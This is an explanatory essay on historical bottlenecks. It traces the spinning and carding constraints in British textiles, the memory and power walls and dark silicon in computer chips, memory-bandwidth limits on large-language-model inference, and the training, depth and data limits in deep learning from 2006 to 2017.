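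The record of inventions does not show the expected response either. O'Brien calculates that the share of recorded textile inventions aimed at preparing fibre and spinning yarn fell from 46 percent in 1720–33 to 23 percent in 1734–53, when the shuttle should have raised it. Across the whole century, O'Brien and colleagues find no tendency for inventions to cluster at one stage of production after a breakthrough at another. Even Kay did not work through the steps in order, since he had built a machine for spinning and dressing worsted (a woollen yarn) three years before the shuttle.

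This evidence has limits. Britain granted only 34 textile patents between 1725 and 1749, so a few inventions can change the percentages a great deal, and a simple count gives the jenny the same weight as a patent for rheumatic patients' stockings. Historians also disagree about what patent counts can show. *Patent Counts and Textile Invention* (Sullivan, 1995), for example, is a reply to the same three historians. Rosenberg's argument about high-speed steel also suggests that a modest shortage could have prompted a very large improvement. The gap of more than 30 years between the shuttle and the jenny is harder to dismiss.

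Robert Allen offers a different explanation in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). British wages were high compared with the cost of capital and fuel, so labour-saving machines were worth developing in Britain when they would have lost money elsewhere. Cheap coal helps to explain the steam engine but not the jenny, which people turned by hand. For the jenny, the argument depends on spinners' wages, for which Allen has only six estimates from 1580 to 1767, none for cotton spinning in Lancashire. O'Brien and colleagues add that textile inventions spread faster in regions where wages had traditionally been low, such as Lancashire and Yorkshire, than in Wiltshire and East Anglia.

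A local shortage of spinners may still have prompted the jenny. Hargreaves lived near Blackburn, where the expanding worsted industry was competing for the labour of the same women. Most weavers there made a cloth for printing that had to be half cotton and half linen, because linen took dye badly and any more of it would have spoiled the pattern. From about 1750 their employers also expected them to arrange the spinning of the cotton. Makers of checks and stripes faced the same rise in cotton prices but could use more linen, which was cheaper. In the terms of the last section, the elasticity of substitution between the two yarns was close to zero for the printing cloth and much higher for checks. The jenny was invented where most weavers could not get around the shortage by using more linen. Even a child could work its first version, which suited weavers who had to rely on their families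 for yarn.

### The limits that drop out of the story

People who tell these histories know which inventions succeeded and can pick out the problems that led up to them. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argue that technologies develop in many directions, and that their development looks like an almost straight line only because of "retrospective distortion". Some of the people who first told these histories also had something to gain. Hahn points out that Radcliffe was advertising a power loom he had invented, and that cotton manufacturers campaigning for free trade liked a story in which ingenious individuals built the industry. That story left out the laws of 1701 and 1721, which had protected the manufacturers from Indian cloth.

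Rosenberg concedes that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and describes one sequence that ended. For centuries, improvements in weapons and armour had each prompted improvements in the other. Firearms broke this pattern in the sixteenth century because armour thick enough to stop a bullet was too heavy to wear. A suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces. Armourers understood the problem and had every reason to solve it, but by the middle of the next century most infantry wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin. A history covering only successful inventions would omit this case and give the false impression that well-defined bottlenecks are always solved.

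Other limits are missing from the traditional sequence because people removed them almost as soon as they appeared. Before the jenny, Lancashire needed about one carder for every three spinners. If those three spinners each produced eight times as much, they would need eight carders, so carding should have become a severe bottleneck. But Hargreaves had already found a way to double a carder's output, and in 1775 Arkwright patented machines for both carding and spinning. Mill owners could then expand the two steps together. The carding shortage can have lasted only about a decade, and the traditional sequence goes straight from spinning to the loom.

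## What limited computers once processors were fast?

A computer's speed depends on how fast its processor can calculate, how quickly memory can supply the data, and how much heat the machine can get rid of. The performance of single processors grew by more than 50 percent a year for 16 years, until the early 2000s, according to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Memory and cooling improved far more slowly. Computer engineers published forecasts of these bottlenecks, with growth rates and dates, whereas historians have to reconstruct those of the cotton industry from patents and memoirs. Later events showed which of the engineers' assumptions were wrong.

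### The memory wall

A computer's main memory consists of chips called DRAM (dynamic random access memory), which store a lot of data cheaply but respond slowly. Designers therefore place a small, fast memory called a cache next to the processor and keep copies of recently used data there. When the processor finds what it needs in the cache, engineers call this a hit. After a miss, it has to fetch the data from DRAM. If p is the share of hits, then

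average access time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × memory time

Engineers measure these times in cycles, the ticks of the processor's clock. Suppose the cache responds in one cycle and 99 percent of accesses are hits. If memory takes 100 cycles, the average is 0.99 + 1, or about 2 cycles. If the processor then becomes five times as fast while memory stays the same, each miss takes 500 of the shorter cycles, and the average rises to 6. Measured in seconds, the average access is only 1.7 times as fast as before, an example of Amdahl's law.

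| Share of hits | Average when memory takes 100 cycles | When it takes 500 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.9 | 50.9 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 99.8% | 1.2 | 2.0 |

In *Hitting the Memory Wall*, Wulf and McKee (1995) used this formula to forecast average memory access times. They assumed that the cache would always keep up with the processor, that 99 percent of accesses would be hits, and that memory started out four times slower than the cache. They also assumed that processors would improve by 80 percent a year and DRAM by 7 percent. The average access would then take 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010.

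In most programs, 20 to 40 percent of instructions use memory. At 20 percent, the processor executes five instructions for each access, so once the average access takes more than five cycles, memory alone determines how fast the program runs. Wulf and McKee called this point the wall and expected computers to reach it in less than a decade. A bigger cache would not help, because they had assumed a perfect one, with only "compulsory" misses, which happen when a program uses a piece of data for the first time.

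The date of the memory wall depends on the cache hit rate. At 99.8 percent the wall was 11 or 12 years away, and at 90 percent it was less than five. The later forecasts depend even more on the growth rates. If processors improve by 50 percent a year instead of 80, the same formula gives an average memory access of about 7 cycles in 2010 instead of 99. Wulf and McKee expected to be wrong in some way. They wrote that every earlier prediction that computers would stop improving had failed because events overturned an unstated assumption.

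Anton Ertl disputes one of their stated assumptions, that misses make up a fixed share of memory accesses. In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, he argues that the number of compulsory misses depends on how much memory a program uses and hardly at all on how many instructions it executes. On a machine that can read one gigabyte a second, a program that uses two gigabytes spends about two seconds on first reads, whether it runs for a minute or a day. Designers can also reduce misses by fetching more data each time. Intel's 486 processor fetched 16 bytes at once, while the second-level cache of the later Pentium 4 fetched 128. A program working through a list of eight-byte numbers would therefore miss on every second number with the 486 and on every sixteenth with the Pentium 4.

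In the table, when memory takes 500 cycles, raising the share of cache hits from 99 to 99.8 percent brings the average access time back down from 6 cycles to 2. Ertl accepts that the gap between processors and memory was widening and that some programs spend their time waiting for data. But caches were also improving, and programmers who knew about the problem rearranged their calculations to reuse data while it was still in the cache, so a program could avoid the memory wall.

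### How engineers postponed the wall

By early 2002, a fast processor could in principle complete about 500 instructions in the time ordinary DRAM took to respond once. Machanick gives this estimate in *Approaches to Addressing the Memory Wall*, a survey of ways to keep a processor busy while it waits for memory.

One way to reduce the time a processor spends waiting for memory is prefetching, which means loading data into the cache before the program asks for it. This works well when a program reads data in a predictable order, but a wrong guess can push useful data out of the cache. Another way is to use a cache that can serve other requests while it fetches missing data from memory. A processor can also keep several threads (independent sequences of instructions) ready and switch to another when the current one has to wait. Putting several simple processors on one chip has a similar effect,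 since they are unlikely to all be waiting at once.

Switching between threads raises throughput when there is other work to do, though it does not make any single thread faster. Much of the gain depends on having many memory requests in progress at once. If a request takes 100 nanoseconds and returns 64 bytes, a processor that waits for each one before making the next receives 0.64 gigabytes a second. With 100 requests in progress, it receives 64 gigabytes a second. The limit can then shift from latency, the delay on each request, to bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second.

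Machanick points out that improvements to DRAM latency are one-off gains, so if processors continued to outpace memory at the old rate, the gap would soon be as large as before. But processor speeds stopped rising so quickly because the chips had become too hot.

### The power wall

Most of the power that a chip uses goes into switching transistors on and off. It follows the formula

power = C × V² × f

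where C is the capacitance (the amount of charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Because voltage enters as a square, lowering it by 30 percent halves the power.

For decades, chip makers could make transistors smaller and faster without making chips hotter. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the rules, now called Dennard scaling, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. If designers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor κ, its capacitance falls by a factor of κ and it switches κ times as fast. Its power and area both fall by a factor of κ², so the power per unit of area stays the same.

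In a typical generation κ was 1.4, which halves the area of a transistor. The table shows how a chip of fixed size changes from the previous generation when voltage falls as Dennard's rules require and when it stays the same.

| | Dennard's rules | Voltage stays the same, clock speeds up | Voltage and clock stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance of each | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
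| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power of each transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Switches per second within the old power limit | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Once voltage stops falling, power density doubles with each generation if clock speed keeps rising. If a chip has already reached the limit of its cooling, only half of it can run at the new speed. As the last row shows, each generation had given chip makers nearly three times as much switching for the same power, but would now give them 1.4 times as much.

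Supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold, but a little current flows even below it. The supply voltage has to be well above the threshold for the transistor to switch quickly, so designers who lower the supply voltage need to lower the threshold too. According to the National Research Council, leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold is lowered. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible, but lowering them to 400 millivolts multiplies it by about 10,000.

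The 1974 paper noted that this part of a transistor's behaviour would not scale with the rest, but it became a serious problem only around the 130-nanometre generation of chips. From then on, voltage fell slowly, if at all, as Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*.

Chips had also been getting hotter while voltage was still falling, because designers raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules allowed. They split each instruction into shorter steps, so signals passed through fewer logic gates per clock cycle. A cycle shrank from 60–90 standard gate delays in the late 1980s to 12–25 by 2003–04. Horowitz and colleagues found that clock speed roughly doubled with each generation and that power density rose 30-fold. Adjusted for better transistors, the Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the 486 but used 23 times the power.

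Air can cool a chip of up to about 130 watts, and even that takes large heat sinks and fans. In May 2004 Intel, the leading maker of processors for personal computers, cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its then-current Pentium 4, along with a related server chip called Jayhawk, as Burt (2004) reported in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*. Instead it brought forward chips with two cores, which are two complete processors on one piece of silicon.

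Intel gave different reasons for the cancellation. Its representative told IT World Canada that it had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties, and that bringing forward the dual-core chips made more business sense. But Paul Otellini, Intel's president, said soon afterwards that heat caused the company's change of direction. In CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*, he says that Intel would otherwise have "run into a power wall", and that nobody can sell desktop processors that use 150 watts. The two explanations are compatible if heat made the business case for faster single processors poor.

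Clock speeds stalled across the industry between about 2004 and 2006 because of limits on power, known as the power wall. By 2009 the industry expected, in its own roadmap, that clock speeds would double at most once a decade. The slowdown undermined the forecast that a memory access would take 98.8 cycles in 2010, which was based on processors improving by 80 percent a year until then. It also postponed the memory wall, the point at which memory speed would limit overall performance.

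### Several cores on a chip

Two slow cores can do the work of one fast core with less power. After the National Research Council adjusted for better transistors, power use in Intel's designs from the 486 to the Pentium 4 rose in proportion to performance^1.73. By that rule, a core with half the performance needs only 30 percent of the power. Two such cores match the original's performance with 60 percent of its power, and using all of the original power for half-speed cores would give about 1.7 times the total performance.

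Extra cores were also a better use of extra transistors. Doubling the transistors in a single core made it only about 50 percent faster, a regularity known at Intel as Pollack's rule. Using the extra transistors for a second core could double the output.

Both calculations hold only if the software can divide its work between the cores. A program written as a single sequence of steps gains nothing from a second core, and on a half-speed core it takes twice as long. Before 2004, an old program usually ran faster on each new processor without any changes. Afterwards, programmers had to find parts of the work that could run at the same time, divide the data and coordinate the results. Even then, any steps that had to run in sequence limited the gain, as Amdahl's law describes. Chip makers had moved the constraint to software, which they did not control, much as Goldratt's factories moved it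 outside the factory when production stopped being the limit.

### Dark silicon

More cores do not remove the limit on power, because each new generation still doubles the number of transistors without halving the energy each one uses. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) estimated how much faster multicore chips could get. They combined industry projections for future transistors with performance and power data from 152 real processors, then used a standard set of highly parallel programs to search for the best chip design in each of five future generations.

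If performance doubled with each chip generation, it would rise 32-fold by 2024. The best designs averaged only a 7.9-fold rise. They also had to leave part of the chip, called dark silicon, switched off. Dark silicon made up 21 percent of the chip at the 22-nanometre generation and more than half at 8 nanometres.

A 7.9-fold gain over five generations is about 1.5 times per generation, close to the 1.4 in the last row of the table above. This agreement makes the result more credible, because the simple calculation uses none of the team's data on processors. It also shows that the shortfall does not depend much on how the cores are arranged. However, the projection covers general-purpose chips running existing kinds of software, and the team concluded that faster progress would need radically different designs.

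*Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) disputed the prediction that chips would go dark. The table shows that designers can run half of the chip at the faster clock speed or more of it at a slower one, with the same total amount of switching. But slower cores need software that is more parallel to deliver the same result, so the slower option puts even more of the burden on programmers.

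Another way to save power is to build a chip for one kind of calculation. The National Research Council compared chips from similar manufacturing generations and found that those made for a single application were roughly a thousand times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors. One proposed climate supercomputer would have used 2.5 megawatts with custom chips and 179 megawatts with ordinary ones. At the time, designing a custom chip typically cost 20 to 50 million dollars, and few markets could repay that. AI later became one that could, and AI chips devote much of their area to multiplying matrices.

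### Back to memory

Memory became a limit again as each core could do more arithmetic per cycle. John McCalpin, who created the standard test of memory bandwidth in 1991, describes the change in an interview, *STREAM Benchmark Author McCalpin Traces System Balance Trends* (Trader, 2016). Over the previous decade, the bandwidth of a processor chip had grown about as fast as its number of cores, so each core received data at roughly the same rate as before. Latency had stayed the same or become slightly worse, while the amount of arithmetic each core could do had continued to grow.

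McCalpin gives the example of the weather model WRF, which in 2006 spent about 30 percent of its running time on memory access and 70 percent on computation. On the processors of around 2015, these shares were reversed, so computation must have sped up by about 5.4 times as large a factor as memory access. By then, infinitely fast arithmetic would have made the model only 1.4 times as fast.

In other programs, memory came to matter less, because scientists moved to more complex simulations that often needed more arithmetic for each piece of data. McCalpin calls this largely accidental. Gustafson observed the same behaviour among users at Sandia, who chose bigger problems when they had bigger machines. Whether memory is the bottleneck therefore depends on the program as much as on the computer.

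### The roofline and the ridge point

Engineers use the roofline model to work out which of the two limits applies to a program. Its main quantity is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations that the program performs for each byte it reads from or writes to memory. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the rule:

highest possible speed = the smaller of peak arithmetic rate and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

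On a graph, the speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak arithmetic rate, then stays flat. The line flattens at the ridge point, where intensity equals the peak arithmetic rate divided by the bandwidth. Bandwidth limits programs below the ridge point, and arithmetic limits those above it.

For example, Nvidia's B200 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first made for images and now the most common one for AI. It can perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and move about 8 trillion bytes a second to and from its memory. Its ridge point is therefore about 280 operations per byte. A program that performs fewer operations per byte leaves some of the chip idle.

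Large language models fall far below this point when they generate text. They produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the intensity is about one operation per byte.

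The 70 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3 model take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. For each token, Nvidia's B200 chip takes 17.5 milliseconds to read them from memory and 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can therefore produce at most 57 tokens a second for a single user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Doubling their speed would make almost no difference, while doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the output.

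Reading a prompt is different because the model has all the tokens from the start, so the chip can load each weight once and apply it to every token. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the intensity is about 1,000 operations per byte, well above the ridge point, so arithmetic is the limit. The bottleneck on the same chip running the same model can therefore change within a second or two, as the model goes from reading a question to writing the answer.

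*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared two older models of similar size on an ordinary Intel processor. BERT-Base processes all the tokens of a text at once, while GPT-2 generates them one by one. The two needed about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer because it moved far more data.

Ertl's objection to the original memory wall argument does not apply here. It depends on programs reusing data while it is still in the cache, and 140 gigabytes of weights are far too large for any on-chip cache. By the time the chip needs a weight again for the next token, other weights have replaced it.

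### Serving many users at once

The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip generates a token for each of many users every time it reads the weights. With 30 users, it does 30 times as much arithmetic for each weight it reads. If bandwidth were the only concern, about 280 users would be enough to reach the ridge point.

However, each user also needs separate memory. To avoid recalculating the whole conversation for every token, the chip stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache and reads them again at each step. For this Llama model, Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for one of 128,000.

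| On one B200 with 180 gigabytes of memory | One user | 30 users |
|---|---|---|
| Data read for each step, at 4,000 tokens per conversation | 141 GB | 179 GB |
| Time to read it | 18 ms | 22 ms |
| Time for arithmetic | 0.06 ms | 1.9 ms |
| Tokens per second, all users together | 57 | 1,340 |

Batching raises the output more than 20-fold, and each user waits only slightly longer for a token. But the 30 users fill the chip's memory while its arithmetic units are still idle more than 90 percent of the time, so memory capacity now limits how many users can be added. With conversations of 128,000 tokens, the chip cannot hold even one user's cache alongside the weights. Companies therefore spread large models over many chips, which then have to exchange data at every step.

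Developers have also redesigned models to read less data. In the Llama 3 models, several parts of the attention mechanism (which relates each token to earlier ones) share one set of stored results. This key-value cache takes up 17 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens in the 8-billion-weight version, compared with 69 in the slightly smaller Llama 2 model, which doesn't share results this way. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 cuts the time to read the weights to a quarter, usually with little loss of accuracy.

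Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. Mixtral uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion. This reduces the arithmetic for each token and, when the model serves a single user, the amount of data read from memory. But all the weights still have to be in memory, because different tokens use different ones. In effect, developers have eased the limits on arithmetic and bandwidth by using more memory capacity.

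### Why faster memory is hard to make

Memory bandwidth has long grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. The ridge point for 64-bit arithmetic therefore rose almost fivefold, and a program at the old ridge point could use only about a fifth of a new chip's arithmetic speed.

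Gholami and colleagues find a much wider gap over 20 years. Peak arithmetic on server hardware grew 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold, and the bandwidth of connections between chips 30-fold. Part of the difference comes from shorter number formats, which alone raised arithmetic speed more than tenfold. Shorter numbers also take fewer bytes, so the 60,000-fold figure overstates how far memory has fallen behind for AI. The 64-bit comparison avoids this problem and still shows a large gap.

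AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips connected by vertical wires. The stacks sit next to the processor in the same package, so a very large number of short connections can link them to it. In 2016 a stack could deliver 307 gigabytes a second, and Nvidia put four on a GPU. The 2026 version, HBM4, delivers 2,048 gigabytes a second per stack under the standard, and Nvidia's Rubin generation has eight stacks. Eight stacks at that speed deliver 16.4 terabytes a second, which would let a single user of the Llama model receive about 116 tokens a second.

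Adding more stacks is difficult because the connections to memory run along the edges of the processor. If a designer doubles the length of each side, the area for arithmetic grows fourfold but the edge only doubles. Taller stacks are also harder to manufacture and package. Ma and Patterson report that HBM became 35 percent more expensive per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth between 2023 and 2025. The price of ordinary DRAM fell by about half between 2022 and 2025. Prices of all kinds of memory jumped in 2026 because of unexpected demand, but Ma and Patterson expect the two trends to continue in the long run.

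The DRAM chips inside the stacks are also improving more slowly. Their capacity used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest fourfold increase, which started from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten years. The International Energy Agency, which Patel and Singh cite, expects a shortage of HBM that began in 2025 to last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers can end such a shortage by building more factories, but they need new designs to overcome the limits of edges and stacks.

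Cerebras and Groq tried to do without DRAM by filling very large chips with the fast memory normally used for caches. This seemed plausible when they started about a decade ago, but language models soon outgrew the memory on the chips, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

Ma and Patterson also suggest using stacks of flash memory, the kind used in phones and memory cards, which could hold about ten times as much as HBM at a similar bandwidth. Flash responds much more slowly and wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit a model's weights, which stay the same during use, but not the key-value cache. Larger memories would also let companies run a model on fewer chips. Using fewer chips matters because they exchange many small messages for each token, and the delay on each message can become the next limit.

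Designers could also stack memory directly on top of the processor, connecting the two across their whole surface instead of along the edge. The shorter distances would save power, since fetching a number from DRAM takes hundreds of times as much energy as calculating with it. But a stack has less surface through which to lose heat than the same chips laid side by side, so cooling becomes difficult again. Ma and Patterson propose running the processor at a low clock speed and voltage, because generating text leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused.

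## What held deep learning back from 2006 to 2017?

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. A neural network passes its input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, through layers of simple units, and numbers called weights determine how strongly each unit affects the next layer. During training, a program gives the network examples with known answers, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error (a step called backpropagation), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

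A simple history would list the obstacles in order: first the training method, then computing power and labelled data, then the depth of the networks and the need to process text one word at a time. To check such a list, one can ask whether changing each input alone improved the results. Many papers from the period contain a test of this kind, because researchers often report what happened when they changed one part of a design. The test can miss cases in which two inputs limit progress at the same time, as when the laboratory needed both another experiment and another analysis to get one more result.

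### Training method or computing power?

Researchers knew about backpropagation by the 1980s, but it worked poorly in networks with many layers because of the vanishing gradient problem. The error signal travels backwards through the network, and each layer can weaken it. If each layer halves it, the signal is about a thousand times weaker after ten layers, so the first layers hardly learn.

In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh got around the difficulty of training many layers at once by training one layer at a time. The first layer learned the patterns in the images without using the labels. Its outputs became the training data for the next layer, and after every layer had been trained, a slower procedure adjusted them all together. They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000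 for testing. Their network misread 1.25 percent of the test digits, compared with 1.51 percent for the best backpropagation network given the same information.

In this comparison, the new network differed in size as well as training method, with an extra layer and about three times as many weights. Training it took about a week on one processor. Other researchers had already reached 0.4 percent error with a different type of network by adding slightly distorted copies of the digits. Hinton and colleagues had not tried this, partly because their final training stage was too slow, so computing power was already holding back the new method.

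In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) went back to plain backpropagation but ran it on a GPU, which was 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. They distorted all the training digits afresh before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. A team using layer-by-layer training had set the previous record of 39.

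| Weights | Training time on the GPU | At a fortieth of the speed | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 23 hours | 39 days | 49 |
| 3.3 million | 44 hours | 74 days | 46 |
| 6.7 million | 67 hours | 111 days | 41 |
| 12.1 million | 115 hours | 191 days | 35 |

The smallest of these networks had fewer weights than the 2006 network but misread 49 digits instead of 125, so most of the improvement came from the distorted images. Distorting digits also uses knowledge about images that the 2006 comparison deliberately left out. The largest network made only 14 fewer errors than the smallest, a difference small enough that luck may have played a part. The GPU mattered mainly because it let the team train on an almost endless supply of new examples. On an ordinary processor, this training would have taken more than a month even for the smallest network.

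### ImageNet and AlexNet

Networks need far more examples to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, and most labelled collections held no more than tens of thousands of images. In 2009 Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published ImageNet, a collection of photographs they gathered from the web and paid online workers to label. By 2014 it had 14.2 million images in almost 22,000 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). A yearly ImageNet contest began in 2010, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among the program's five best guesses.

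Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes their network, now known as AlexNet, which had eight layers and 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two GPUs. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on ImageNet images from outside the contest. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error of 18.2 percent, so most of the lead did not depend on averaging or extra data.

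The images alone had not been enough. Contestants in 2010 and 2011 had about as many, but the winners relied on hand-designed features and had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 percent. If the 40-fold GPU speedup that Cireşan and colleagues measured also applied to AlexNet, training it on a single ordinary processor would have taken more than a year.

GPUs alone would not have been enough either, because of overfitting. A network with too many weights for its data can memorise the training examples and do badly on new ones. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, which is little for 60 million weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored versions of each image. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training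 step. Dropout reduced overfitting but roughly doubled the number of steps needed, so the team was in effect using computing power to make up for some of the missing data. This approach could hardly have worked with the main earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, which had fewer than 20,000 images in 2010.

The training method had also improved. In older networks, a unit's output levelled off as its input grew. AlexNet's units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. In a test on smaller images, a network with the new units reached the same training error six times faster than one with the older units, a gain equivalent to that from a much faster chip. The team did not use layer-by-layer training, although they expected it would have helped.

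Several inputs passed the one-change test in this work. Widening the network to use a second GPU cut the error by 1.2 percentage points. Training first on all 15 million images then in ImageNet cut it from 18.2 to 16.6 percent, though that network also had an extra layer. The team expected to improve its results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

### Why deeper networks got worse

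By 2014 the leading entries in the contest had 19 and 22 layers, with error rates of 7.3 and 6.7 percent. Researchers had largely overcome vanishing gradients by choosing initial weights more carefully and rescaling the signals between layers. Networks with tens of layers could learn without layer-by-layer training, but beyond a certain depth, adding layers made the results worse.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared plain networks with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The 56-layer network did worse on both new images and its training images, which rules out overfitting. In principle it could match the 20-layer network by copying those 20 layers and having the other 36 pass their input on unchanged, but training did not find this solution. A similar problem appeared on ImageNet and remained when training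 was made three times as long, so more computing power was not the solution.

The team's remedy was to add a shortcut, or residual connection, around every few layers, which adds the layers' input to their output. If x is the input and F(x) is what the layers calculate, the next layers receive F(x) + x. The layers then only have to learn a correction to x, and if x needs no correction, training can push their weights towards zero. The shortcuts add no weights and almost no arithmetic, so the ImageNet comparison between networks with and without them changes almost nothing else. The table gives the share of images for which each network's top prediction was wrong.

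| | Plain network | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Shortcuts hardly changed the final error of an 18-layer network but greatly reduced that of a 34-layer one. The difficulty of training deep networks therefore limited only people who wanted more than about 20 layers, as the leading teams now did. Kaiming He and colleagues won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57 percent by averaging the predictions of six networks. The deepest had 152 layers but needed 11.3 billion operations per image, compared with 19.6 billion for the previous year's 19-layer network.

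Why the plain networks failed is less clear. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) attributes the failure to vanishing or exploding gradients, but He and colleagues had checked the gradients in their plain networks and found them healthy. The shortcuts may also have reduced the problem without removing it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that, in simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss, a measure of error, by 3.5 without shortcuts and by 1.5 with them.

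Once researchers could train very deep networks, data soon became the limit on CIFAR-10. The test error of residual networks fell from 8.75 percent with 20 layers to 6.43 percent with 110, then rose to 7.93 percent with 1,202. The largest network made almost no mistakes on its training images. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" attributes the network's worse test result to overfitting, since it had 19 million weights and only 50,000 training images.

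### Reading a whole text at once

In work on text, a more serious limit was having to process words in order. Most leading translation systems used recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update a running summary after each, so a 1,000-word text takes 1,000 steps. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that each summary depends on the one before, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text, and extra processors cannot run the steps at the same time. Engineers could keep a GPU busy by training on many texts at once, but its memory could hold only a few long ones.

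*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, which does without the running summary. Its attention mechanism compares all pairs of words directly, and a code attached to each word records its position. Because the whole text is available during training, the GPU can make these comparisons at the same time. Comparing all pairs takes more arithmetic, since a text of 1,000 words involves a million comparisons and doubling the length quadruples that number. But GPUs had spare capacity, and a transformer set a new record in translation after 12 hours of training on eight of them.

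This is Goldratt's second step, getting more out of existing capacity. It also made later purchases of GPUs more worthwhile, because developers could use more of them on the same text. However, the record doesn't show the effect of this change alone, because attention also addressed recurrent networks' tendency to lose information from early in a text. The step-by-step limit did not disappear entirely, since a trained transformer still has to write its answers one token at a time.

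### Would more images have helped?

Networks had grown deeper and computing power had increased every year since 2012, but image recognition researchers still trained their models mostly on the same million or so ImageNet pictures. By 2017 the winning error in the ImageNet contest was 2.25 percent, compared with about 5 percent for a trained person, and the classification part of the contest ended (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

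In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested whether data had become the limit again. They trained one 101-layer residual network on ImageNet and another of the same type on 300 million images from Google. Software had labelled the Google images, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The researchers then adapted both networks to find objects in photographs. On a standard test, the network trained on ImageNet scored 34.3 out of 100 and the one trained on Google's images scored 36.7. When they used random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million Google images, the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount.

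More data clearly helped, but 250 times as many images raised the score by only 2.4 points. Computing power was also scarce. Four passes through the 300 million images took two months on 50 GPUs, and the team stopped there, although the full schedule was about ten. The score had risen from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.8 after four.

The extra images helped larger networks more, adding 3 points with 152 layers but less than 2 with 50. An earlier team had trained on 100 million images and found that the results levelled off. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to the team's smaller networks, although its labels were also noisier. If they are right, changing only the amount of data gave the team a misleading answer because network size was also limiting the results. Researchers later used scaling laws to estimate how much data, computing power and model size each contribute.

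### How clean is the sequence?

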